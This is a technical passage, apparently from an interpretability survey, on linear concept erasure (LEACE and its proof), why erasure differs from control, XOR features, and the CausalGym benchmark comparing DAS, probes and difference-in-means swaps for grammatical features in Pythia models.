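Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved why it works. They showed that three statements are equivalent:

- All classes have the same mean vector.
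- Every entry of the vector has zero covariance with the label.
- No linear classifier achieves a lower expected loss than one that ignores the vector, for any convex loss. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, is convex.

The key step in the proof uses the fact that a linear classifier's average output over a class equals its output at the class mean. With a convex loss, the average loss over the class is at least the loss at that average output. So if all the class means are equal, a linear classifier can do no better than giving the same output for every input.

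With two classes, the covariance between vector and label is

Cov(x, z) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀),

where z is 1 for plural and 0 for singular, p is the share of plurals, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the class means. This is a single vector, so the covariance has rank one. Deleting that one direction removes everything a linear classifier could use.

Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), does this with the smallest possible average change to the vectors. For a two-valued label, their formula reduces to

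r(x) = x − [(x − μ)·u / (δ·u)] δ, with δ = μ₁ − μ₀ and u = Σ⁻¹δ,

where μ is the overall mean and Σ the covariance matrix of the vectors. The formula measures the feature along u but subtracts it along δ. In the example, u is parallel to (1, −1) and δ is (2, 0), so (g + t, t) becomes (t, t). Number is gone and t is intact in both entries. If the vectors have mean zero and vary equally and independently in all directions, u equals δ, and LEACE is the plain projection in the table, as *MidSteer* proves.

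The theorem holds for any binary label. If a researcher labelled sentences by tossing a coin, deleting one direction would still be enough to stop a linear classifier from predicting the labels of those sentences. R-LACE's success with a single direction is therefore no evidence that models store gender or grammatical number in one dimension.

The choice of method also affects what researchers conclude about a model. Belrose and colleagues repeated the *Amnesic Probing* experiment on parts of speech in BERT, one layer at a time. With 18 parts of speech, LEACE deleted 17 directions, while INLP deleted 360 and still left parts of speech partly readable. The deletions harmed BERT's predictions most at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE.

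"LEACE: Perfect Linear Concept Erasure in Closed Form" erases information about parts of speech from every layer of LLaMA-7B, an earlier Meta model. LEACE raised the model's loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while an older method that ignores correlations between features raised it to 3.24. Deleting random directions had no measurable effect. The model evidently depends on information about parts of speech, but the older method would have greatly exaggerated how much.

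### Why erasure is not control

These methods prevent only linear classifiers from recovering a feature. After the 35 rounds of INLP, a small neural network still recovered gender from the GloVe vectors with 85.0 per cent accuracy, and after R-LACE, non-linear classifiers were still over 90 per cent accurate. The MLPs in a transformer's later layers may also be able to use the remaining information.

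Removing non-linear information is much harder than removing linear information. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no general method can do it without damaging the vectors, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) proposes a projection that deletes an adjustable number of directions. Deleting more directions removes more of the concept, but also more of the other information in the vectors.

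The linear guarantee also holds only on average over a whole dataset. *Null It Out* points out that gender might be unreadable across all professions but still readable among nurses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore separates erasure over the whole dataset from erasure within each group. Similarly, number could be linearly unreadable over all sentences but readable in those with a plural attractor.

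Erasing a feature gives both classes the same mean, whereas controlling it to switch the verb requires moving a vector from one value of the feature to the other. The best direction for one purpose may be a poor choice for the other. In the earlier example with vectors (g + t, t), if the later layers recover g by subtraction, a swap along (1, −1) controls their answer completely, but deleting that direction leaves number partly readable. If the later layers read only the first entry, the same swap moves that entry only halfway to its value for the other number.

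### The exclusive-or

For some features, linear erasure has nothing to remove. The standard example is the exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Sentences like "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela" have this structure, because they are true if they contain "not" or the city is in the country, but not both.

If a model stores the two inputs as the two entries of a vector, the feature is false at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and true at (0, 1) and (1, 0). When the four points are equally common, both classes have the mean (0.5, 0.5). Because the means are equal, LEACE leaves the vectors unchanged.

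No linear classifier gets all four points right. A linear classifier computes w₁x + w₂y + c and answers "true" if the result is positive. If it is right on (0, 1) and (1, 0), both results are positive, so their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2c, is positive. If it is also right on (0, 0) and (1, 1), both of those results are zero or negative, so their sum, which is also w₁ + w₂ + 2c, cannot be positive.

A linear classifier can label three of the four points correctly, for example by answering "true" whenever x + y exceeds 0.5. This is consistent with the theorem that no linear classifier beats a constant when the class means are equal, because the theorem is about convex losses and accuracy is not one. Under cross-entropy, the best linear classifier for these points assigns a probability of one half to every point. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes a similar point about scores that measure how well a classifier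 ranks examples.

Even the last step of a language model, the softmax over output words, can recover an exclusive-or. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) consider four clusters of vectors, one in each quadrant around the origin, where opposite quadrants share a label. Suppose four output words have the weight vectors (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), all multiplied by a large number. The softmax then puts nearly all the probability on the word whose weights point into the vector's quadrant, so the predicted word reveals the label. Ravfogel et al. prove that such a leak is impossible for a simplified family of classifiers with only two output classes, but a language model chooses among many thousands of words.

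The feature is also hard to change with a fixed vector. Suppose the later layers check whether exactly one entry is above 0.5. Adding (1, 0) flips the answer for (0, 0) and (0, 1), which become (1, 0) and (1, 1). But it turns (1, 0) into (2, 0) and (1, 1) into (2, 1), where the answer stays the same. No other fixed vector flips all four points either. Reflecting the first entry around 0.5 flips them all, because it adds 1 when the entry is 0 and subtracts 1 when it is 1.

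A coordinate swap also flips all four if the source differs from the base only in the first entry. The feature still doesn't lie along one direction, because going from false to true raises the coordinate in one pair, from (0, 0) to (1, 0), and lowers it in the other, from (1, 1) to (0, 1). But if a researcher builds every minimal pair this way, the swap succeeds every time, and the feature seems to lie along one direction.

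This could happen with grammatical number. A model might store the number of the attractor and, in a separate entry, whether the subject matches it. The subject's number would then depend on both entries, as in an exclusive-or. CausalGym's pairs change the subject and keep the attractor fixed, so the match entry changes in every pair, and swapping it always switches the verb. Yet a high value in that entry indicates a plural subject after a plural attractor and a singular subject after a singular one. If the two kinds of attractor were equally common, the difference in means would miss this entry because the opposite changes cancel, but DAS could find it easily.

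A researcher can expose the problem by checking whether the coordinate changes in the same direction in every pair, or by including pairs that vary the other input. Swapping the first entry has no effect on these added pairs, and no single direction flips both kinds of pair.

Geiger and colleagues give two examples of what a successful swap may have moved. In the first, they trained a network to judge whether two comparisons have the same result. Its inputs are w, x, y and z, and the correct answer is (w = x) = (y = z). Distributed alignment search (DAS) found how to swap the result of each comparison with 100 per cent accuracy, so it identified the two results that determine the answer.

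In the other example, a language model judged whether one sentence implied another that differed by a single word. DAS again reached 100 per cent, for a binary feature recording whether one word implies the other, as "dog" implies "mammal". Closer analysis showed that the part of the vector DAS swapped held the identities of the two words rather than the relation between them.

### Models that compute exclusive-ors

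A model can make an exclusive-or linear by computing it and storing the result in a third entry. The four points become (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1), so the third entry alone gives the answer. A model would plausibly do this only for combinations it needs.

In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Marks (2024) found that Llama-2-13B linearly represents the exclusive-or of two features (whether exactly one of them is present) even when the combination has no obvious use. Marks had set out to disprove a suggestion by Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind that models do this. Marks tested statements about the locations of cities, half of them containing "not", with "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. One exclusive-or was whether a statement began with "Alice" or contained "not", but not both. Linear probes on a middle layer detected this and every other exclusive-or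 that Marks tried with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy.

As a control, Marks shuffled the model's weights. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", but their accuracy on the exclusive-or of the two was no better than the 75 per cent that a linear classifier gets from the two inputs alone. So the result did not come from the size of the vectors or the shape of the network. Marks did not test whether swapping these features would change the output.

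Replies to Marks's post report mixed results from attempts at replication. One researcher combined the "Alice" prefix with the sentiment of Amazon reviews in an unnamed internal model. Probes classified each of these two features with over 90 per cent accuracy, but their exclusive-or with at most 75 per cent accuracy. Others tested the small model Pythia-70M, where accuracy on the exclusive-or exceeded 75 per cent only in the last layer at one point in training.

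Another reply proved that a vector needs roughly 2^(n/2) entries or more to make the exclusive-or of every subset of n independent features linearly readable. Llama-2-13B's activation vectors have 5,120 entries, so 25 features would already be too many for the model to make all of these combinations readable.

One of several explanations proposed in the replies is interference. If the same attention heads carry two features, each may be represented slightly differently when the other is present, and a probe can detect even a small difference if it is systematic. Another explanation, from a later reply, is that a circuit for one logical operation on two inputs tends to make other operations on those inputs linearly readable too, so the exclusive-or may be a by-product.

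These extra features complicate one-dimensional swaps. With the third entry, changing the first input from 0 to 1 moves the vector by (1, 0, 1) if the second input is 0, but by (1, 0, −1) if it is 1. These two steps are perpendicular, so a direction fitted on sentences where the second input is 0 would have no effect on sentences where it is 1.

The problem is smaller if the exclusive-or is weaker than its inputs. If its entry is half as large, the steps are (1, 0, 0.5) and (1, 0, −0.5), with a cosine similarity of 0.6. This is the kind of imperfect alignment between contexts that Yang and colleagues studied. In Marks's data, the exclusive-or varied much less than "Alice" and "not". A probe for true statements that Marks trained on "Alice" sentences worked well on "Bob" sentences, but probes transferred much worse from statements without "not" to statements with it.

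## The CausalGym test on 29 grammatical tasks

Small made-up vectors can only show when a one-dimensional swap should work. To find out whether trained language models store grammatical features in a way that allows this, Arora and colleagues tested nine models on 29 grammatical tasks, using seven methods to choose the direction of the swap.

### From SyntaxGym to templates

The tasks come from SyntaxGym. In *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020) modelled its test suites on experiments with human readers. There were 34 suites, most with 20 to 30 items. Each item is a small set of sentences that differ only in the grammatical feature under study. A model passes an item if its surprisals are in the right order. A word's surprisal is −log₂ of the probability the model gives it.

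One suite uses garden-path sentences like "The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home", where readers stumble at "found" because they have taken "kicked" for the main verb. Replacing "kicked" with "forgotten", or writing "who was kicked", removes the ambiguity. A model passes if each change makes "found" less surprising, and if switching to "forgotten" reduces the surprise less when "who was" is already there. The suites cover 16 of the 47 phenomena in the chapter summaries of a standard syntax textbook, by Hu and colleagues' count.

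Fifty items or fewer are too few to fit a direction and test it on new sentences, so Arora and colleagues turned each suite into a template. All items in a suite have the same sequence of regions, such as a subject, a preposition and a second noun, so words from different items can fill the same slots. To make a minimal pair, their program picks a singular and a plural subject, then fills every other slot with the same words in both inputs. They removed by hand any options that would produce doubtful sentences.

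SyntaxGym's original release had 33 suites. CausalGym dropped two, on nested clauses, because they could not supply pairs of grammatical sentences. It also merged six suites on reflexive pronouns into three and added a task on the gender of pronouns, for a total of 29 tasks. The table gives one example from each group.

| Group | Tasks | One input and its next word | The other input and its next word |
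|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 4 | The guard behind the managers → is | The guards behind the managers → are |
| Licensing | 7 | The farmer that loved the actors embarrassed → himself | The farmers that loved the actors embarrassed → themselves |
| Garden paths | 6 | While the students dressed, the comedian → was | While the students dressed the comedian → for |
| Clause structure | 4 | While the lawyers lost the plans → they | The lawyers lost the plans → (full stop) |
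| Long-distance dependencies | 8 | I know that the uncle grabbed → him | I know what the uncle grabbed → (full stop) |

Licensing means that one word is allowed only if another word earlier in the sentence permits it, as "no" permits "any". In the clause-structure example, "while" opens a subordinate clause, so the sentence still needs a main clause. In the last row, "what" is the object of "grabbed" even though it comes at the front of the clause. Linguists call "what" the filler and the empty place after "grabbed" the gap.

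For each task, Arora and colleagues sampled 200 pairs and used each pair in both directions to make the 400 training examples, so the two classes were equally common. They made the 100 test examples from another 50 pairs. No test sentence occurs in the training set, but both sets use the same template and words.

The models belong to the Pythia family, which the research group EleutherAI trained on the same texts in the same order. They range from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. On average across the tasks, the smallest model gives the right word a higher probability than the wrong one 62 per cent of the time and the largest 89 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But the largest model is still close to guessing on a few tasks, such as the one where four layers of reported speech and thought separate "what" from its gap, on which it scores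 52 per cent. A swap can't have much effect there, because the model hardly distinguishes the two inputs.

### Seven ways to choose the direction

Every method returns a direction **a**, which the experiment uses in the same coordinate swap. In the table, x is an activation vector, μ₁ and μ₂ are the average vectors of the two classes, μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix.

| Method | How it chooses a | What it uses |
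|---|---|---|
| DAS | minimises −Σ log p*(source's word) | class labels and the model's output after the swap |
| Linear probe | fits P(class 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·x + c))) | class labels |
| Difference in means | a = μ₁ − μ₂ | class labels |
| Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) | a = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂) | class labels |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | maximises Σ ((x − μ)·a)² | vectors only |
| k-means | a = m₁ − m₂, the centres of two clusters | vectors only |
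| Random | draws a random vector | nothing |

In the DAS and PCA rows, Σ in front of an expression means a sum over the training examples. Each method fits a separate direction for every layer and every region of the template, so the benchmark tests whether one direction is enough at a given layer and region, not whether the same direction works in all layers. The two inputs in a pair can split into different numbers of tokens, so the swap always takes place at the last token of a region.

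DAS begins with a random direction and takes four examples at a time. It performs the swap on each one and computes a loss, which is high if the model still gives the source's word a low probability (p* in the table). Gradient descent then turns the direction slightly to reduce the loss, while the model's weights stay fixed. After 100 steps, DAS has used every training example once.

With so little training, the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, makes a large difference. In the 70-million-parameter model, DAS reached an average score of 5.57 on the tuning examples with the learning rate used in earlier work, and 7.55 with a rate five times as high. Arora and colleagues used the higher rate.

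In the original version of DAS, by Geiger and colleagues, the targets come from a small program that researchers think the network might be implementing. If changing one of the program's variables would change its answer, the swap should change the network's answer too. Success is the share of swaps after which the network and the program give the same answer.

Researchers have to choose the layer and the number of dimensions, and the number of dimensions can affect the result even for a feature with two values. In Geiger and colleagues' network for comparing two pairs of objects, each intermediate result is either "same" or "different". When the layer had 16 numbers per input pattern, giving each result one dimension produced agreement on 88 per cent of the training examples, compared with 97 per cent for two dimensions and 100 per cent for eight.

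The linear probe in CausalGym is a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. For most models, Arora and colleagues tried two penalties and reported the probe with the better average. A heavy penalty pulls the probe towards the difference in means. In Emneby and colleagues' formula for the birth-year probe, a very large penalty makes the weights proportional to the covariances, which point along the difference in means when the label has two values. Logistic probes behave the same way. The scores in the largest model are consistent with this. The probe averaged 3.42 with the lighter penalty and 3.08 with one ten times as heavy, which is closer to the difference in means' average of 2.91.

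LDA assumes that the two classes form clouds of the same shape around different centres, and finds the direction that best separates them. It gives large weight to directions along which the vectors hardly vary, much as the unpenalised probe does in Emneby and colleagues' formula. This probably explains why LDA does so badly on the benchmark, although Arora and colleagues don't offer a reason. Having only 400 examples to estimate a covariance matrix for vectors with thousands of entries must make LDA less accurate, but this can't be the whole explanation, because LDA scored just 0.11 in the smallest model, whose vectors have 128 entries.

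PCA and k-means do not use the labels. PCA takes the direction along which the vectors vary most, and k-means divides the vectors into two clusters and takes the direction between their centres. They can find grammatical number only if it is the most prominent difference among the sentences.

### Scoring a swap

CausalGym's measure is the log odds-ratio. For a base with the next word y_b and a source with the next word y_s, it is

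log [ (p(y_b) / p(y_s)) × (p*(y_s) / p*(y_b)) ],

where p is the model's probability on the base without the swap and p* is its probability on the base with the swap.

Suppose that after "The author near the senators" the model gives "is" a probability of 0.50 and "are" 0.05, so the odds are 10 to 1 for "is". After the swap, "is" has 0.10 and "are" has 0.40, so the odds are 4 to 1 for "are". The log odds-ratio is log(10 × 4) = log 40, or about 3.7 with natural logarithms. If the swap had changed nothing, the score would be log(10 × 1/10) = log 1 = 0.

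The score can be positive even if the swap doesn't change which of the two words is more likely. If the swap had only reduced the odds for "is" from 10:1 to 2:1, the score would be log 5, or 1.6, and "is" would still be more likely. In this example, "are" becomes more likely only when the score exceeds log 10, or 2.3. The score also doesn't depend on the probabilities of other words, so probabilities of 0.0001 for "is" and 0.0004 for "are" after the swap would give the same 3.7, even though the model would almost certainly output a different word.

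To get one score per task, Arora and colleagues average the scores of the 100 test examples at each layer and region. They then take the highest average in each layer and average these over all layers. For example, in a model with three layers, the swap might score 4, 2 and 0 at "author" and 0, 1 and 4 at "senators". The highest scores are 4, 2 and 4, so the overall score is 3.3.

A high score therefore requires a good direction in every layer. If a layer spreads the feature over two tokens, only one of them counts, which lowers the middle score in the example. Picking the best region on the test examples raises all the scores a little.

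### Results in the largest model

These are the averages over all 29 tasks for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The last column gives each average as the factor by which the odds move towards the source's word.

| Method | Average log odds-ratio | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9.95 | about 21,000 times |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 31 times |
| Difference in means | 2.91 | 18 times |
| k-means | 1.87 | 6.5 times |
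| PCA | 1.81 | 6.1 times |
| LDA | 0.27 | 1.3 times |
| Random | 0.01 | 1.0 times |
| Full swap, for comparison | 4.20 | 67 times |

Random directions score low, so the effect of a probe or a difference in means doesn't come from merely disturbing the vector. If the later layers responded linearly, a random direction would on average produce the full swap's effect divided by the number of entries in the vector, which is almost nothing when there are thousands of entries.

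Most methods improve with model size up to 410 million parameters and then level off. The difference in means, for example, averages 1.04 in the smallest model, 3.22 at 410 million parameters and 2.91 in the largest. DAS averages 3.94, 10.24 and 9.95 in the same three models.

PCA's results depend heavily on the task. On the four clause-structure tasks in the largest model, its scores are within 0.01 of those for the difference in means. The sentences in each pair differ in whether they open with "while", and this difference seems to dominate the variation at the best positions. On the three subject-verb number tasks, PCA scores only about 0.3, while the difference in means scores between 3.4 and 4.3. The vectors have a usable direction for number, but finding it requires labels, which PCA doesn't use. The nouns in these tasks vary from sentence to sentence, and differences such as that between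 "guard" and "author" presumably outweigh the difference between singular and plural.

DAS moves the odds much further than replacing the whole vector does, so its score doesn't measure the share of a feature it has captured. Arora and colleagues attribute much of DAS's advantage to its access to the model's output, because it also performs well when they replace the right answers with arbitrary words.

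### One dimension against the whole vector

The full swap better shows how much the simpler directions capture, because it transfers the whole feature, however many dimensions it occupies. The table shows the largest model's results on some of the tasks. The percentages are calculated from the scores in CausalGym's appendix, and the probe is the one with the lighter penalty.

| Task | Difference in means | Probe | DAS | Full swap | Means as share of full swap | Probe as share of full swap |
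|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb number, with a prepositional phrase | 3.44 | 4.16 | 4.93 | 4.56 | 75% | 91% |
| Gender of a pronoun | 1.37 | 3.58 | 4.18 | 3.81 | 36% | 94% |
| "Any" after a negated subject | 3.75 | 3.73 | 10.46 | 4.03 | 93% | 93% |
| Gap after a preposition (filler_gap_subj) | 6.47 | 6.57 | 12.97 | 6.69 | 97% | 98% |
| Garden path with a comma and a modifier (garden_npz_obj_mod) | 0.95 | 1.54 | 17.55 | 2.55 | 37% | 60% |
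| Cleft ("What the young man did was") | 1.43 | 4.53 | 14.71 | 5.81 | 25% | 78% |
| Average of all 29 tasks | 2.91 | 3.42 | 9.95 | 4.20 | 69% | 81% |

Each method is scored at its best token position in each layer, so the scores for the difference in means and the full swap may come from different positions. A share of 93 per cent therefore doesn't mean that the direction reproduced 93 per cent of the full swap's effect at a single token. A method can also score higher than the full swap, as DAS did.

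With that caution, a single direction comes very close to the full swap for "any" and for the gap after a preposition. In the gap task, "My friend reported that the uncle forged the painting with the help of" is followed by "him", but if "who" replaces "that", the next token is a full stop. The difference in means, which requires only two averages, gets 97 per cent of the full swap's score.

Part of this success comes from the design of the templates. In ten tasks, the two inputs differ by one function word, such as "no" for "the" or "that" for "who". The share for the difference in means is 82 to 103 per cent in these tasks and 25 to 78 per cent in the other 19. When "No" or "The" is the first word of the input, only two vectors are possible at that position in each layer, because later words can't influence earlier ones. The difference in means therefore points exactly along the difference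 between those two vectors, and a one-dimensional swap there is identical to a full swap.

This doesn't explain the whole result, because the scores average over all layers, and in later layers the effect moves to tokens whose vectors vary between sentences. A direction that worked only at the first word would do badly there. The high shares are still better evidence for the later layers than for the early ones, where the setup partly guarantees success.

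On the gender task, the probe's single direction achieves 94 per cent of the effect of the full swap, so one direction is nearly enough. The difference in means achieves only 36 per cent, which reflects a poor choice of direction rather than a need for several dimensions.

A share of 36 per cent may not be enough to change which pronoun is more likely. If "he" is 10 times as likely as "she" after "John walked because", and "she" is 10 times as likely as "he" after "Jane walked because", fully swapping these odds would score log 100, or 4.6. The two pronouns become equally likely at half that score, so with symmetric odds like these, a direction that achieves about a third of the effect leaves "he" ahead.

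The garden-path task is harder to interpret. For example, "While the students dressed, the comedian who told bad jokes" should continue with "was", or with "for" if the comma is removed. Neither the difference in means nor the probe comes close to the full swap. DAS scores almost seven times as high as the full swap, so some direction strongly influences the choice between "was" and "for", but the information about the comma may not lie along that direction. It is unclear from the table whether a better method would find one direction that does what the full swap does, or whether the feature needs more dimensions.

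In the six number tasks, three on subject-verb agreement and three on "himself" and "themselves", DAS scores 0.90 to 1.12 times as high as the full swap. The gender task is also in this range, at 1.10, but in all the other tasks DAS scores at least 1.39 times as high. Because DAS was free to overshoot, its agreement with the full swap on the number tasks is some support for treating number as one-dimensional at these positions. The probe adds to this support, scoring 0.91 to 1.11 times as high as the full swap in the subject-verb tasks.

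The gap between the probe and the full swap widens in larger models. The probe's average is 99 per cent of the full swap's in the model with 160 million parameters. This share then falls with every increase in size except one, where it stays level, and reaches 81 per cent in the largest model. Larger models may use more dimensions for the same feature. Or the probe may just find the right direction less accurately, because larger models have longer vectors and it still has only 400 examples to learn from. The share for the difference in means shows no such trend and stays between 69 and 77 per cent across all nine models.

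### How the mechanism forms during training

EleutherAI saved copies of the Pythia models throughout training, so researchers can repeat an experiment at different stages of a model's training. Arora and colleagues did this with the one-billion-parameter model for two of the tasks: "any" after a negated subject and the gap after a preposition.

In the fully trained model, information about the negation in "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" passes from "No" through "that" and "has" to "landed". After 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, swaps worked at "No" in all layers but the last, and at "landed", so the model apparently copied the information directly from the first word to the last. By step 2,000, "has" had become important in the middle layers, and the effect at "No" was limited to the early ones. By step 3,000, "that" had become important too.

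The model took longer to learn the gap task. At step 2,000, swaps worked at "that" or "who", at the "the" right after it, and at the last token, "of". Swaps at the main verb, "forged", began to work only after step 10,000.

Arora and colleagues conclude that the model learns these mechanisms in discrete stages rather than gradually. The tokens that mattered in each layer were largely the same under probes and DAS, so the result isn't specific to DAS.

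Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, studied a similar question and found steady growth. They tested the same one-billion-parameter model at six points in training, but replaced whole activations instead of one coordinate. For embedded questions such as "The man knows who the teacher liked", the effect of the replacement rose at every checkpoint and was close to its final strength by step 4,000. For pseudo-clefts such as "Who the dancer is listening to is", which are about 15 times rarer in a sample of English text, the effect was still below its final strength at step 10,000.

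The two accounts are partly compatible. Arora and colleagues asked which tokens take part in the mechanism, and Kumon and Yanaka measured how strong the effect is. A token whose influence grows steadily can seem to join the mechanism suddenly, when its influence becomes large enough to notice. Checkpoints a thousand steps or more apart also can't show whether a change between them was sudden. The evidence for the order in which tokens join is stronger than the evidence that they join abruptly.

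Kumon and Yanaka also traced which parts of the model copy the information. An attention layer has several heads, and each copies its own kind of information between tokens. For seven constructions with a filler and a gap, they found that the same few heads carry the information to the last token, mainly two in layer 7 and one in layer 9 (layers are numbered from zero). The effect of a swap at the last token rises sharply around layer 7, as expected if these heads deliver the feature to that token.

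They found no such common mechanism for words like "any". The most important components depended on which word permitted "any", such as "no", "if" or a superlative. So a direction that controls "any" after "no" might have little effect after "if". CausalGym only includes sentences with "no", so its high score on this task applies only to that construction.

### New vocabulary, other constructions and other languages

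CausalGym covers only English and one family of models, and it always compares only two words. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that other languages and other training data might lead to different mechanisms.

The two-word comparison is a particular problem for "any" because the score also depends on the probability of "some", which has little to do with whether the grammar allows "any". Kumon and Yanaka instead compared the probability of "any" after an input that permits it with its probability after one that doesn't, and measured how the intervention changed this comparison.

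They also argue that CausalGym doesn't sufficiently test whether its directions generalise. When they fitted DAS on one vocabulary and tested it on sentences with entirely different words, the results varied considerably. Replacing whole activations, which involves no fitting, gave consistent results on both vocabularies. DAS may therefore pick up details of the words it was trained on, and a test set built from the same word lists would not reveal this.

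Other evidence suggests that DAS directions aren't limited to a single template. In three Pythia models, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, fitted one-dimensional swaps on some constructions and tested them on others. For example, a direction fitted on questions such as "I know who the man liked" might be tested on clefts such as "It was the boy that the man liked", where the filler is an ordinary noun.

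In sentences with a single clause between filler and gap, the directions had a significantly larger effect on the other constructions than on either of two control tasks, at every position. One control was subject-verb agreement. The other had the same kinds of next words as the filler-gap tasks, but the choice between them depended on whether the verb takes an object. This makes it less likely that the directions simply promote a full stop over "him". The transfer was stronger when the fillers were both people or both things, and it did not seem to extend from sentences with one clause to sentences with two.

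Boguraev and colleagues found directions that capture something common to several constructions, but Kumon and Yanaka's results cast doubt on how much of their effect such directions keep with new words. The two findings are compatible because a direction can lose a good part of its effect and still do much better than a control.

*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to fifteen languages and to four models outside the Pythia family. The models were mGPT and tiny-aya-base, which are multilingual by design, and two small versions of Meta's Llama 3.2. The tasks covered subject-verb number agreement, pronoun gender, and gaps in embedded questions. Not every language appears in every task. Chinese, for instance, is absent from the subject-verb task because it doesn't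 mark number on verbs.

Researchers fitted a one-dimensional swap in one language and tested it in the others. For example, a direction for grammatical number fitted on English sentences like "The man near the cabinet" would have to switch the Italian verb from "è" to "sono" after "L'uomo vicino alla tavola". Directions transferred between languages significantly better than they did to unrelated constructions or to the same sentences with arbitrary next words. The effect was larger for languages with similar grammar, in all three tasks and at every position. Model size by itself made no significant difference.

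These results make it unlikely that one-dimensional control is peculiar to English or to Pythia's training data. The directions are also harder to explain as a by-product of particular words, because English and Bulgarian share little vocabulary. But Boguraev and colleagues scored each position by its best layer, whereas CausalGym averages over all layers. Success on their measure therefore shows that a direction works in at least one layer, which is a weaker claim than control in every layer.

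They also point out that their gender task has no strictly wrong answer. "James lied because she told him to" is fine if an earlier sentence mentioned Mary, as is "John walked because she" in CausalGym. But the models nearly always chose the pronoun that matched the person just named. Across all three tasks, they chose the expected word at least 90 per cent of the time on 115 of 128 templates.

All of these one-dimensional experiments use sentences built from templates. Kumon and Yanaka found the same pattern for fillers and gaps in naturally occurring sentences, but they replaced whole activations.

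## Whether a successful intervention shows that the model uses the direction

In the largest Pythia model that Arora and colleagues tested, swapping the coordinate along one direction learned by DAS changes the log-odds by 9.95 on average, while replacing the whole activation vector changes them by only 4.20. This is odd because the full replacement also copies the coordinate along the DAS direction. If the model simply kept the feature along that direction, copying the rest of the vector should make little difference.

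### How a part can outdo the whole

Let d again be the difference between the source's vector and the base's, and let a be the learned direction. Then

d = (d·a)a + r,

where r is the rest of the difference, at right angles to a. The DAS swap adds the first term to the base vector, and the full swap adds both. So adding r on top of the DAS swap must pull the log-odds back, by at least 5.75 on average. The true figure may be higher, because the full swap's 4.20 comes from its own best positions and DAS may do best elsewhere.

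One possible reason is that r holds information the model uses to moderate its prediction. Another is that no real text produces the altered vector, which has the source's value along a and the base's values everywhere else, so the later layers may respond to it unusually. A third is that DAS chose a by minimising a loss that keeps falling until the source's word has a probability of 1, even if the model would give that word only 0.4 when running on the source itself. A direction that overshoots therefore gets a lower loss than one that reproduces the source's behaviour.

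These explanations overlap. In the earlier example with d = (1, 0) and w = (0.6, 0.8), a swap along the direction halfway between d and w changed the log-odds by 0.8, and the full swap changed them by 0.6. The one-dimensional swap adds (0.8, 0.4) to the base, so r is (0.2, −0.4). Adding r lowers the log-odds by 0.2 even though nothing in the model opposes the change. The base and the source have the same second entry, so the −0.4 in r only removes the 0.4 that the one-dimensional swap added.

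If the later layers respond linearly, the most effective direction for a single pair always lies halfway between d and w, and it changes the log-odds by

(|d||w| + d·w) / 2,

where |d| and |w| are the lengths of the two vectors. The full swap changes them by d·w. For the best direction to outdo the full swap by the 2.4 times seen in Pythia, d and w would need to be about 75 degrees apart, which is still closer than unrelated directions usually are in a space with thousands of dimensions. Even at 90 degrees, where the full swap has no effect at all, the best direction changes the log-odds by |d||w|/2. Real later layers are not linear, and DAS has to find one direction for a whole task, so these figures are only a guide. But they show that a large excess needs no special mechanism in the model.

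### Control tasks

Arora and colleagues repeated every task with arbitrary answers to estimate how much of DAS's effect comes from the search itself. In the gender task, "dog" replaces "he" and "give" replaces "she", while the sentences and their division into two classes stay the same. No model has learned to predict "give" after a woman's name, so a method that succeeds on this control task has created a new connection between the sentences and the output words.

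John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks for probes in 2019 because a sufficiently powerful probe can memorise which label goes with each input. They subtracted a probe's accuracy on nonsense labels from its accuracy on real labels and called the difference selectivity. Arora and colleagues define selectivity as the log odds-ratio on the real task minus that on the control task. Their control task uses the words "dog" and "give", which they took from *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), where the words were used to test an extension of DAS.

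The table shows the results for the largest model. The last column is calculated from the scores for individual tasks, leaving out the two cleft tasks.

| Method | Effect on the real words | Selectivity | Selectivity without clefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 | 2.51 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 | 3.31 |
| Difference in means | 2.91 | 2.85 | 2.76 |
| Full swap | 4.20 | 4.36 | 3.78 |

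DAS drops from first place by a wide margin to last. It was slightly more selective than the probe in the three smallest models, but less selective in models with 160 million parameters or more.

The probe and the full swap have higher selectivity than raw effect because the control score subtracted from the effect can be negative. Suppose a swap raises the log-odds of the right word by 4 but moves the control words "dog" and "give" by 1 in the wrong direction. The selectivity is then 4 − (−1) = 5. Arora and colleagues subtract the control score at each layer and position before they pick the best position, so the average selectivity can exceed the raw effect only if some control scores are below zero.

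The cleft tasks are the extreme case. The full swap scores 5.81 on "What the young man did was", but its selectivity is 12.71. This is probably because "give" is a verb and fits this sentence about as well as the expected "make", whereas neither fits after "What the young man ate was". A swap that works would therefore change the probability of "give" as well. "Give" also agrees with "guards" and not with "guard", so it isn't neutral in the subject-verb number tasks either. Whether this raises or lowers the selectivity depends on which class the researchers paired with "give". Without the clefts, the selectivity of both the full swap and the probe falls below their raw scores, although DAS still ranks last.

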